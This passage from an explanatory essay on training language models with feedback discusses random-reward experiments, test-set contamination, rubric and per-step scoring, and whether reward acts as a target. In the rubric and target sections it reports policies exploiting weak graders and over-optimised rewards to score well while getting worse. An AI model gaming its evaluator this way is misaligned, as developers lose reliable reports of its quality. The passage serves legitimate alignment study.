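A more damaging objection is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that many MATH-500 problems had leaked into the training data of Qwen's mathematics models, and suggests that random rewards largely strengthen memorised solutions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates this switch to memorisation in particular layers of the network. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so it partly assumes the explanation it is investigating.

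In reply, Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, which contamination of Qwen-Math could not explain. This conflicts with the failures Shao and colleagues found in Llama models. Chen and colleagues also describe a conflicting experiment by Oertell and colleagues, in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

Results on newer test questions give some support to the contamination objection. On AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition, Shao and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers raised scores by 15.3 points and rewarding answers by coin flip raised them by 10.2. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Some of the gain on older tests therefore probably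 came from recall, although harder or less familiar questions could also produce this pattern.

The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least beat what the original model can do with a few examples in its prompt, which requires no training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team found that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the model's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

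These explanations disagree about whether the model had useful habits, memorised answers or merely an unsuitable prompt. In all of them, the model already had the ability before it was trained with rewards, much as the pass@k results suggested for most ordinary training. The evaluator still matters, because some correct answers depend on who is asking. A model can know the answer to a mathematics problem from pretraining, but it may not know that the library keeps reserved books for three days. If it usually promises a week, random rewards might make it give that wrong answer more consistently.

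### Richer feedback

If verdicts carry too little information to the policy, developers can ask judges for richer feedback. At the help desk, a verdict on an arbitrary reply carries only about a third of a bit. A judge who names the right reply supplies four bits, and 64 such corrections settle every kind of request. A written critique can do the same if it explains what the borrower needed. But this richer feedback requires the judge to know the right reply, whereas a verdict only requires the judge to recognise it.

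Scores for individual steps help with long tasks. Suppose a twenty-step attempt fails, and the first mistake is equally likely to be at any step. A judge who points out that mistake supplies 4.3 bits more than one who only reports the failure. The policy can then keep the steps before the mistake, which a single score for the whole attempt would have discouraged along with the rest. This works best when the steps can be judged separately, as in Ashby's reducible machine. When they can't, a step that looks wasteful may prove necessary ten steps later.

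A rubric divides a judgement into several items, such as whether the reply gives the right date and whether it mentions the fine. Ten yes/no items can carry up to ten bits, but only if they vary independently and the training uses them separately. If the developers add them up into a score from 0 to 10, the score carries at most 3.5 bits, and about 2.7 if each item is met half the time. If they then set a pass mark, the result carries at most one bit, a tenth of what the items could carry separately.

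Additional bits may also be wrong, as in the experiments where a weak grader credited policies with rubric items they had not met. Each added item is another judgment the evaluator can get wrong, and the policy can exploit that error.

### Feedback as a target and feedback as shaping

How good the evaluator has to be also depends on what feedback does to a policy, which alignment researchers dispute. Some think feedback defines a target and training searches for whatever scores highest, so a strong enough search will find behaviour that scores well without being good. On this view, improving the reward whenever it fails is only a partial remedy, because developers first have to notice the failure. Their judgement is then the real feedback signal, and it has gaps too.

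Others reply that the reward is only an input to the algorithm that changes the policy. If developers penalise an assistant whenever they catch it lying, each update weakens whatever produced the lie. The result might be an honest assistant, or one that has learned some odd rule, but nothing guarantees it will pursue high scores. People are a partial precedent, since they like positive feedback but don't generally devote their lives to maximising it. Defenders of the first view answer that a good enough search will favour a policy that does pursue high scores, provided such a policy is possible and training can find it.

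The coin-flip experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback always acts as a target. When a fair coin decides the reward, every policy gets the same reward on average, so there is nothing to aim for, yet the Qwen model's behaviour changed systematically. The over-optimisation curves are hard to reconcile with the idea that feedback never acts as a target, because policies trained for long enough found replies that scored highly but were worse. Neither result shows what a policy pursues, if anything, but they suggest that describing feedback as a target becomes more accurate as optimisation increases.

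If feedback is a target, the evaluator must be right about every outcome the policy could reach, including high-scoring ones that nobody has seen yet. The evaluator only needs to be right about the far fewer replies it scores during training if feedback just shapes the policy, but it may also have to detect how the policy arrived at them. For example, a library assistant can give the correct return date by looking up the record or by guessing. Rewarding the correct date reinforces both methods, but only looking up the record will keep working when the lending period changes. Scoring individual steps could distinguish the two, provided the written steps reflect how the assistant produced the date.

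Developers also use feedback outside the training algorithm, when they compare finished policies and choose which to release. Feedback acts as a target there, whatever its role during training. Choosing the best of 64 policies by test score adds at most six bits of selection. If the tests have the same blind spot as the reward model, some of that selection may favour the policy that best exploits the blind spot.
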